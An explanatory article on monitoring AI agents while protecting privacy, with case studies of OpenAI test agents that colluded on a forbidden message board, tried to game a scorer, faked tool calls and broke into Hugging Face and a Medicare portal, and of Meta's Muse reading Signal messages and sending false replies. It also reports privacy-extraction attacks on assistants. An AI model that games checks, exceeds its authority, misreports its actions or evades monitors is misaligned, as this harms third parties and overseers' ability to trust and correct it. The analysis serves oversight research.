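# Privacy-preserving monitoring of AI agent interactions

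## Who sees an agent's traffic, and what a monitor needs to know

Privacy-preserving monitoring of AI agent interactions is the attempt to check what AI agents do without reading more of people's private information than the check requires. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its provider is the company that runs the agent or its underlying model, and its counterparty is the other agent, service or person it deals with. A monitor is whoever or whatever checks the agent's activity, either as it happens or afterwards. The monitor may be the provider, an employer, an outside auditor, a regulator or the principal.

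One reason to monitor AI agents is that they can take a string of consequential steps before any human notices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people will have little reason to trust widely deployed agents unless somebody checks what those agents do. But an agent that runs a person's errands goes through that person's letters, diary and bank account, so a record of the agent's activity may also be a record of the person's private life, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out. Hammond and colleagues accept both points and call for new technology that would let people monitor agents while protecting privacy.

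### Ana's appointment

Suppose Ana needs to see a specialist. She tells her agent to find an appointment this month and get her health insurer to approve it. The agent may share her name, her policy number and the dates she is free, but not her diagnosis. The insurer must get any medical details from her doctor.

The agent begins with two tool calls, which are structured requests to an outside system. It reads Ana's calendar, then searches her mailbox for the doctor's referral. The referral names the diagnosis, so the agent now has the one fact it must not share. It sends the clinic's agent Ana's name and free dates, and gets back three possible slots. It then sends the insurer's agent her name, her policy number and the slot she would prefer. The insurer's agent asks what the appointment is for. If all goes well, Ana's agent declines to say and refers the insurer to her doctor. Once the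 approval arrives, it books the slot and adds it to her calendar.

Several companies can read at least some of an agent's traffic. Chan and colleagues note that a provider can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the agent, though it may choose not to store them. A company that supplies a tool sees only the requests that concern its own service.

| Party | What it can read by default |
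|---|---|
| The provider of Ana's agent | Ana's instructions, the calendar entries and letters that the agent opened, and both conversations |
| The calendar and mail services | The agent's requests to them, and the diary and mailbox that they already store |
| The clinic, and the provider of its agent | Ana's name, her free dates, and anything else her agent writes to the clinic |
| The insurer, and the provider of its agent | Ana's name, policy number and preferred slot, and anything else her agent writes to the insurer |
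| Companies that carry the messages | Sender, recipient, time and size, and the text too if nobody has encrypted it |
| Ana | What her agent reports back, and the full log if the provider lets her see it |

If all three agents run with the same provider, that company can see every side of the interaction. Chan and colleagues think agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through one intermediary, but they warn that governments or providers could abuse that position. If someone instead runs a freely downloadable model on their own hardware, no provider sees the traffic, and outside oversight becomes much harder.

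Companies that only carry messages still see metadata, which is data about a message other than its content, such as sender, recipient, time, size and frequency. Metadata can be enough to embarrass Ana, because if the clinic treats only one kind of illness, the address on the message more or less reveals her diagnosis. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists this sort of inference among the risks of agents in its report *Agentic AI* (2026), using the term "special category data" for the legal class that includes health information.

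### The other people in the data

Ana agreed to all this, but her sister and her colleague did not. When the agent looks for a referral and some free dates, it also reads what her sister wrote last week about their mother's failing memory and the entry in Ana's calendar about the colleague's sick leave.

*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) illustrates the problem with three people. Alice and Bob both let their email company analyse their mail. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the company learns a good deal about Carol, who has not consented to the analysis.

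Removing the private parts beforehand is hard because they sit in the same sentences as the useful parts. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a test of assistants that deal with outside agents, uses invented mailboxes to show this. In one email, a woman writes to her partner about the house they hope to buy. A property company's agent needs to know that the couple want two or three bedrooms and can afford the closing costs. The same email gives both their salaries, the date of a fertility consultation, and her father's recent promotion and employer.

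In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages and draft and send replies. The user must grant access to the message history, the full disk, the names of contacts and the Mac's automation tools, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*. The other people in the conversations get no prompt, so one person can hand over years of messages without their permission, as Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate a particular person, relates this complaint to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Someone who texts a sister has not thereby consented to a software company storing and analysing the message. The paper proposes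 that messaging platforms notify the other party, honour a refusal for each conversation and allow people to withdraw access later.

Sometimes the principal is not the person in the data either. Suppose Ana's employer pays for the agent and has set it up to run her diary. The employer is then the principal and has a fair claim to know what its agent has been doing, but the log it would read contains Ana's diagnosis. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that agents which operate across personal and professional life make the privacy problem worse, and that protections built for one person and one agent may not be enough when several agents share information. It may also be unclear who must answer to Ana under data protection law, which distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. The ICO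 lists how to allocate those roles among its concerns about agents, and the trade association techUK, in its account of the report, notes that allocating them is harder when several companies supply parts of one system.

### Confidential towards whom?

Ana can lose control of her diagnosis if her agent tells the insurer or if someone monitoring the agent reads it. Confidentiality towards the counterparty and confidentiality towards the monitor need different protections, and Ana can have either without the other. Her agent might refuse every question from the insurer while the provider's log contains the full referral, and an agent whose provider keeps no log could still discuss her illness with anyone who asks.

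Agents do give such things away. Gomaa and colleagues gave an assistant access to a user's emails, finances and medical history and had it plan a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with an outside agent. The outside agent slipped in requests for private facts, each with a plausible excuse, as the insurer's agent does when it asks what the appointment is for. The study used 611 such attacks across twelve invented users. Between 37% and 88% succeeded, depending on the model, and the more capable of the seven models tended to leak more. The models date from 2025 and the outside agent always tried to extract private facts, so these are not rates for ordinary business today. Still, the results suggest that an instruction such as Ana's is a weak safeguard on its own.

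In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted personal details in the email of an agent's owner and had someone else ask for the messages indirectly. The agent handed over the text unredacted. Data can also be exposed without an attacker. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that a model may gather data it does not need while doing legitimate work, and that outside tools often collect more than they need.

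Catching leaks of this kind is a large part of a monitor's purpose. But to catch the agent telling the insurer about Ana's illness, a monitor seems to have to find the illness in the message, which reveals it to the monitor too. Protecting her secret better from the insurer therefore seems to mean exposing more of it to the monitor.

### Four questions for a monitor

How much a monitor has to read depends on what it wants to find out. It may ask any of four questions:

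- Was the action within the agent's authority?
- Who answers for it?
- Are many agents together doing something that no single one of them shows?
- What happened, looking back?

To judge whether an agent had the authority to act, a monitor compares the action with the agent's mandate. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the mandate as the record of what an agent may do on its principal's behalf, including goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints. Ana's mandate has a goal (an appointment with the insurer's approval), a duration (this month) and a constraint (not disclosing the diagnosis). The monitor needs only a list of recipients to check whether the agent wrote to anyone besides the clinic and the insurer. To check whether the agent disclosed the diagnosis, it seems to need the text of the messages, or a reliable answer about the text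 from something that has read it.

The mandate itself is sensitive. For example, a rule that software can apply to stop an agent from mentioning a disease will often have to name the disease. Even a good match between action and mandate does not prove that the agent took on the task the principal meant, because the principal sees only the traces the agent leaves, not its internal state.

To establish who is responsible for an action, a monitor needs to know which agent acted, for which principal, with which provider, and under which instruction. It needs these identifying details more than the content of the exchange. Delegation makes them harder to get. If the clinic's agent passes the scheduling to a contractor's agent, Ana's agent has no agreement with the contractor, and the clinic may not want to reveal who the contractor is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero,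 2026) proposes that each agent monitor the one it delegates to and send a signed summary back up the chain. Ana would then rely on the clinic's agent to monitor the contractor's agent as well as to arrange her booking. A permanent identifier on every action would make it easy to trace who was responsible, but it would make it just as easy to link Ana's appointments, purchases and travel.

Group behaviour is hard to monitor because the evidence is spread across many places. Suppose ten thousand agents each reserve three slots at the clinic and cancel two of them the night before. Each agent is doing its job, but together they make the clinic's diary useless. Price collusion also takes more than one agent, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor might look for prices that move together. In such cases a monitor may need only a few figures and a contact graph, which records which agents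 contact which, when and how often. A contact graph of personal agents also reveals a good deal about their principals' dealings.

Other cases seem to require a monitor to see content. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker split a harmful programming job between Claude 3 Opus, which was more capable and had strict safeguards, and a version of Llama 2 70B, which was weaker and had its safeguards disabled. Together, the two models produced the vulnerable code that the attacker wanted 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for individual models. Each half of such a job can look harmless to the provider that handles it. A monitor might have to compare the two conversations to recognize the harm, but providers do not ordinarily share their customers' conversations with one another.

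Reconstructing events afterwards requires records that somebody kept before knowing they would matter. This is usually an activity log, a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Even a complete log may leave out the fact in dispute. Suppose Ana's agent was also filing an expense claim that morning, using the same calendar and mailbox. If her diagnosis then turns up in the claim, she will want to know which task the agent opened the referral for, but the log shows only that it opened it at 10:02.

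In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in general that if a log does not record the delegation behind each action, the same entries are consistent with more than one way of assigning the actions to delegations. (The paper's worked example fails because the two assignments it contrasts are identical, but the proof does not depend on it.) They propose attaching an identifier for the delegation when the agent acts. In this case, a monitor can attribute actions more accurately without opening prompts or messages.

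### Checking during the act and keeping records

A monitor can check Ana's agent as it acts or review the records a month later, and the choice matters a good deal to her. A live filter could read each outgoing message, block any that mentions the diagnosis, and keep no copy. Chan and colleagues stress that live checks require no stored logs. They report that by 2024 some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models without logging, subject to live monitoring for abuse, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

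Live checks have to produce a decision immediately, so they work best with clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool or a spending limit. They don't help Ana if the insurer denies in March that it approved her visit in January, or help with harm that nobody could have recognised at the time. Records help in both cases, but a thief, a court or a curious employee could also read them.

Much then depends on who holds the records and how detailed they are. In the blog post *Visibility into AI Agents*, which summarises the paper of the same name, Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a particular tool, without knowing the exact inputs and outputs. Ana could also keep the log herself. That would protect her from the provider, but an auditor would then have to rely on a record kept by an interested party.

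### The privacy techniques in brief

Tomašev and colleagues note that when data are not sensitive, it is most efficient for the agent to reveal everything. The techniques below are for sensitive data.

Aggregation gives the monitor totals or summaries over many people instead of individual records. It protects Ana less when the group is small. Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change a published result. With a strict bound, the clinic's weekly booking figures would look much the same with or without her data.

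Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. Ana's agent could send an encrypted request to a checking service, which would return an encrypted verdict that the key holder can decrypt. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Three insurers could use it to count the customers they have in common without pooling their lists. Some designs of either kind are safe only against semi-honest parties, which follow the agreed procedure but try to learn what they can from what they see. A party that departs from the procedure may defeat such a design.

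A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep its contents hidden from the machine's operator. A monitoring program could examine Ana's messages inside one and release only its verdict. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running there. With it, Ana doesn't have to take the operator's word, but she still has to trust the chip's maker.

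A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's agent might prove to an auditor that its message to the insurer contained only the permitted items, without showing the message. Someone must first turn an instruction like "do not share my diagnosis" into a statement precise enough to prove.

### Five points of comparison

Anyone who wants to compare one way of monitoring agents with another needs to know the same five things about each.

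1. Who sees readable data? Encryption may shut out the provider, but the text has to be readable somewhere, if only on Ana's own device or inside a sealed processor.
2. What does the monitor learn? It may get the full text, a summary, a count, or a yes or no. Even a yes can be revealing, if the alarm goes off only for messages about a particular illness.
3. What must Ana, the monitor and the counterparty trust? Possible answers include a company's promise, a chip, a piece of software, and the assumption that two firms will not secretly compare notes.
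4. What does it cost? Computing time and money count, and so does delay. A check that takes a minute may be tolerable for a hospital booking and useless for an agent that makes a thousand calls an hour.
5. What can it not answer? A method that shows beyond doubt that Ana's agent wrote only to the clinic and the insurer may have nothing to offer on whether it told either of them about her illness.

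## The Hugging Face break-in: what reading agents' messages revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents left behind tens of thousands of messages to one another and a record of their reasoning. OpenAI and a small group of outside researchers read both and learned things they could hardly have learned any other way, which is a strong argument for letting monitors see what agents write.

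### The break-in and its discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant each of them to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had instead set up a shared message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

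Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The rest of the chronology comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual account activity on an internal system. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials, and OpenAI realised that the intruder was probably its own agents.

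OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams observed agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders to a network activity alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and linked it to another such board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

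OpenAI ran these agents and could have read everything they wrote. Access to content evidently does little good if nobody reads it, or if readers don't recognise what they have found.

### What only the text could show

Wijk and colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

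Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that they were looking for the answers to the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answer, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. A record of who contacted whom could not have revealed that hundreds of agents were acting on this false belief.

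The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about scale. An AI tool labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. This disagreement matters because securing the solutions would not deter an agent that wants to know how the scorer works.

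The transcripts also show that agents knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Wijk and colleagues scanned 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that thought the attack was part of their task and found none. A monitor could have detected from the destination alone that the agents were not authorized to access Hugging Face, but it would have needed to read their messages to tell whether they had misunderstood their instructions or ignored them.

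Some behaviour makes sense only when someone reads several agents' messages together. Agents near the end of their computing budgets agreed to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. Without the messages, such a run might look like an ordinary crash. The messages also helped OpenAI find a cause, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model has ever solved.

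### What metadata would have shown

Metadata would still have revealed a good deal. OpenAI had forbidden these agents to communicate, so any contact between two of them was a reason to investigate, whatever they wrote. Hourly counts would have shown the traffic peaking on 11 July, and connection records could have shown requests reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI found most of the transcripts it gave the outside researchers through a simple search for the board's address. The June and July alerts also came from patterns of activity and did not require anyone to read the agents' reasoning.

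But metadata could not easily have shown what the agents were cooperating on. In the first hours, most of them were helping one another solve their tasks properly, although they were not allowed to help. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to trick the scorer. A contact graph might look much the same at both times. It would also be far less useful as an alarm among customers' agents, which constantly contact one another for their work.

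Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had produced them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by matching credentials and an account name that appeared in both. Even a detailed record of an intruder's actions may not identify the provider or the principal behind them.

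The break-in also shows how hard it can be to separate metadata from content. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, so a list that an engineer might reasonably treat as metadata contained the whole conversation. A monitor that discarded the names to protect privacy would have lost the evidence, and keeping them would have meant reading the messages.

### Who did the reading, and whom they had to trust

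The outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, supplied the data and had the right to redact their report. OpenAI cited intellectual property in letting them publish only thirty verbatim passages of reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

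To check some of what they received, they picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But they could not inspect OpenAI's systems directly, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside their remit. Fortune (2026) discussed these limits in September, when it reported that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. In that case, outside researchers had only public traces. They saw the activity stop after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI and inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

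AI did most of the reading in METR's investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the researchers delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

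The records were not entirely reliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. The researchers recognised these cases partly because the agents openly discussed the technique in their reasoning. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. A log that listed only the tools each agent used could have been wrong, and it would not have included the reasoning that could reveal the error.

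Hugging Face read its logs with an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, running on its own hardware. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, neither the logs nor the stolen credentials in them left the company's systems. This kept the text more private, since no outside AI provider received it, although Hugging Face could still read it.

### The Medicare portal

The second case depended even more on records. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

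Nobody appears to have noticed the breach at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began searching its past activity for other misbehaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

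That was almost eight weeks after the event. If OpenAI had deleted its test records after a month, neither side would probably have found out. A live check might have caught the agent in June, but only if someone had already specified what to look for. Later reviewers could search old runs for a kind of behaviour they learned about in July. European law imposes competing duties to keep logs and to keep little data.

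Metadata would have helped less in this case than it did with Hugging Face. An agent researching medical spending would be expected to visit a health statistics site, so a list of the sites it visited would have looked normal. According to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency, the agent read parts of program files and settings on the site, listed files, and created a small test file. Someone would need the agent's commands and their results, or equally detailed server records, to establish that.

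The same difficulty arose with the other Australian sites. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contacts with three of them appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. But in its December timeline, Information Age reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

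Keeping records did not lead to a prompt warning. OpenAI emailed the agency through a public inbox for security tips on 10 September, and staff first saw the message the following afternoon. OpenAI attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It said it had notified the organisations concerned, but did not say in that statement how many there were. The week before the Medicare case became public, OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misbehaviour by its agents.

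Searching so many records is expensive. By early August, OpenAI had used AI models to scan over 7 billion logs and spent 3 million hours of processor time on the Hugging Face investigation. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing cost an estimated $4 million to $15 million. This estimate does not cover all of the later review.

### From test traffic to customers' traffic

In both cases OpenAI was the principal, the provider and the first monitor. It was reading the records of its own agents doing its own tests, and those records held few private facts about its users. The confidential material in the Hugging Face records was mostly Hugging Face's credentials, code and data, and technical details that OpenAI wanted to keep from competitors. The two incidents show that reading agents' text can be very valuable, but they do not settle whether a provider should read the text of its customers'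 agents.

The reasoning could be the most sensitive part of the log for a customer such as Ana, from section 1. Her agent might tell the insurer nothing about her diagnosis, but could well write it down while working out what to withhold. The reasoning, which was the most useful evidence of motive in July, would then reveal the diagnosis she had asked her agent to keep private.

OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning used to concentrate on its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI has since extended it to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and says it aims to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools. Automated monitors examine reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as deception or data theft. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within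 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this claim in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the claim. For customers who use its coding product, OpenAI recommends a narrower check, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Like other live checks, it would not need a permanent log.

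OpenAI says much less about privacy. It reports that the incident did not affect customer data, but this statement is about the break-in, not the new monitoring. According to a secondary account by AI News, OpenAI considered user privacy equally critical in its earlier system for coding agents and designed that system to report problems only in narrowly defined ways. The August plan lists the types of misbehaviour that the monitors look for and the staff they alert. It does not say whether "all work" includes customers' agents or, if so, how long OpenAI will keep those agents' reasoning and who may read it.

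## Meta's Muse and Signal: the privacy of users and of the people they write to

A personal assistant's records are far more private than the test records OpenAI searched. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, released a personal assistant agent called Muse in September 2026. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reports that people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. Its mishaps that autumn make a strong case for confidentiality, because Muse read messages from some people who had never installed it.

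### A keyboard sale in Toronto

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace sale as an experiment. Muse agreed a price for his keyboard with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's home address. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 that evening. At 9:27 Robb's account sent him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available and did not know about the sale. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, these times come from Robb's screenshots, which do not explain why the agent acted as it did.

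It is not entirely clear whether Muse exceeded its authority by sending the address. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing a report in the Guardian, states that Robb had entered it as the pickup location but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. A seller who names a pickup location normally expects some buyer to learn it, but Muse lacked Robb's approval of this buyer on this evening. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for home addresses would also flag every properly arranged pickup.

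Usman had a grievance too. He had brought his wife and daughter, and he told the Guardian he had thought all along that he was writing to Robb.

Robb found out late that night, when Muse messaged him that the automatic reply had been false, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. Other users have had less reason to rely on an agent's reports of its own actions.

### Employees' reports about Signal

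Signal is a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, though she had "definitely" not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read push notifications, which often include the text of a new message.

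Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce the access. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Both times it bypassed the Connector, Meta's official tool for linking an app to Muse, and relied on permissions granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

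The testers asked for the messages, whereas the employee says Muse brought up her sister's message unprompted. Signal also has an interest in the result because it criticizes such agents and competes with WhatsApp. Still, the tests show that the permissions granted during setup were enough for Muse to access the text of the messages.

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, had made a similar complaint about Apple's Messages app. He says he refused Muse access to his messages, yet it suggested a column based on a chat with his podcast co-host and mentioned a deadline his editor had set. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied that it had used notifications, not the messages themselves. According to 24tv.ua's *Meta Muse отримала доступ до приватних повідомлень без дозволу користувача*, a second-hand account in Ukrainian, Aten then found that Muse had been copying his messages to Meta's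 servers and had reached row 187,462 of the message database on his device. He could not establish how many messages it had sent.

### Meta's replies

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that these were "isolated incidents" and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. He also said that the model had hallucinated many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts, and that Meta had already dealt with them.

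The reply about permissions has some merit. Google, which makes Android, also pointed out that people must deliberately let an app read their notifications. But someone who allows this so that an assistant can mention a delivery may not realise that the same permission exposes encrypted conversations. Even a user who understood the permission could consent only for herself, not for the people who message her.

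Hallucination might explain a different group of incidents. In a chat about fishing weather, Muse gave one employee the balances of accounts at two banks, although he had never discussed banking with it. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the figures or they belonged to somebody else. To settle this, Meta would need a record of the text the model had received, or would have to compare the figures with other customers' data. So a company may need to keep private records, or search them, to find out whether it has leaked any. Hallucination cannot explain the Signal tests, in which Muse retrieved real messages.

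Two dozen posts may seem "isolated" beside 10 million downloads, but they came from Meta's own staff, who are a tiny share of Muse's users. Meta also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The employees' posts are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary users, but the tests are less affected, since the outside testers presumably had the public version.

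### Why encryption does not keep an agent out

Whittaker (2026), Signal's president, sets out its objection in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. Suppose Ana's sister writes about their mother's memory on Signal instead of by email. The message travels encrypted, and Ana's phone decrypts it so that she can read it. An agent with access to her screen or notifications can then read it too. A copy may go to the agent's database or to a remote server, neither of which Signal controls. This doesn't break the encryption, as IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out about Muse, because the agent reads the message after the phone has decrypted it.

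Whittaker is concerned about the agent, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who monitors it. If the provider logs what the agent read, the log contains the sister's message, and an auditor who opens the log to check on Ana's agent reads about the mother's memory. Neither the sister nor the mother agreed to this, and they may not know that Ana has an agent.

A log can also keep messages that Signal users have set to delete themselves after a certain time. In 2025 Signal warned that Recall, a Microsoft feature that stores screenshots in a searchable database, could keep such messages indefinitely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*. An activity log kept for six months would likewise preserve them past the sender's time limit. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that withdrawing the agent's access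 later does not undo the copying.

Copies also attract thieves. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker called an agent's access to messages and contacts an "attack vector", a way for an intruder to get in. Journalists and politicians use Signal because exposure could harm them or the people who write to them.

Whittaker's argument is much stronger against access by default than against Ana asking her agent to summarise one chat. Signal has never been able to protect a sender from the recipient, and Ana could always show her sister's message to a friend or photograph the screen. But then Ana would be choosing to share a particular message, and her sister could judge whether to trust her with it. An agent with standing permission may copy every conversation without either of them making a choice.

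### Signal's screenshot block

Signal first used a screenshot block against Recall, which captures a Windows screen every few seconds. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal marked its window with the flag that film companies use to stop people copying films, so a screenshot shows an empty window. On 20 November 2026, two days after Reuters published its investigation of Muse, Signal announced similar protection for phones.

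| System | What Signal does | Gaps that Signal acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default | Agents may still find messages in stored files |
| Android | Blocks screen capture when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen | Signal cannot detect this on every version of Android, and stored files remain exposed |
| Mac | Advises users to add Signal to the list of apps that Siri may not read | Signal cannot reliably block screenshots |
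| Windows 11 | Has blocked screenshots by default since 2025 | Some screen readers and magnifiers may not work |

The new block mainly targets assistants built into the operating system, such as Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence. It does not stop an outside agent from reading notifications, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, so it leaves open the route Muse took on Android. Apple has restricted the route Muse took on the Mac, but the change arrived in a test version of macOS and does not revoke permissions users have already granted, IBTimes UK reports. People who set up Muse in September may therefore get no protection from Apple's change unless they withdraw those permissions themselves.

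Users can also turn the block off. iPhone users can pause it for ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. Whittaker warns that turning it off exposes both the user and their contacts. The contacts can't prevent this, because the setting works only on the device where it is turned on. Ana's sister can keep every protection on and still have her messages read on Ana's phone.

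Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete. She wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to exclude an app from AI access to its screen, files and notifications without damaging the app. She also wants the companies to document what their agents do with data, since Signal's engineers have spent months trying to work it out themselves. She does not think confidential computing, which processes data inside trusted execution environments, is a complete answer, because the companies that run it would still decide how much privacy people get.

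An exclusion that worked would keep Ana's Signal messages out of her agent's logs, because the agent would never receive them. It would also make the agent less convenient, because the agent could not find a referral that her doctor had sent on Signal. Her sister's message is in her mailbox, which the exclusion would not protect.

### AudAgent, a monitor on the user's side

Users have good reasons to want a check that depends on neither the agent nor its provider. Meta's terms hold them responsible for what Muse does, according to Reuters, and Aten's experience suggests that an agent's explanation of its own conduct can be wrong. NewCore, which sells security for agents, reported a starker example. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on NewCore employees' accounts. The bot denied the attempts, and its history showed none of them, according to Daily Caller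 News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a program that a user can run alongside an agent to check whether the agent follows a privacy policy, either the provider's published one or rules the user has written.

It starts by turning the published policy into rules. Several language models read the document separately and extract a list of entries, each with five parts:

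- the type of data
- the conditions under which the company collects it
- the purposes for which the company uses it
- the third parties to whom the company discloses it
- how long the company keeps it.

Under its policy, for example, OpenAI collects location data when people use its services, uses it to give more accurate answers, and may disclose it to hosting and customer-support firms. Zheng and colleagues cite a 30-day limit on keeping chats. AudAgent compares the models' entries, treats different wordings of the same point as equal, and keeps the entries that most of the models produced.

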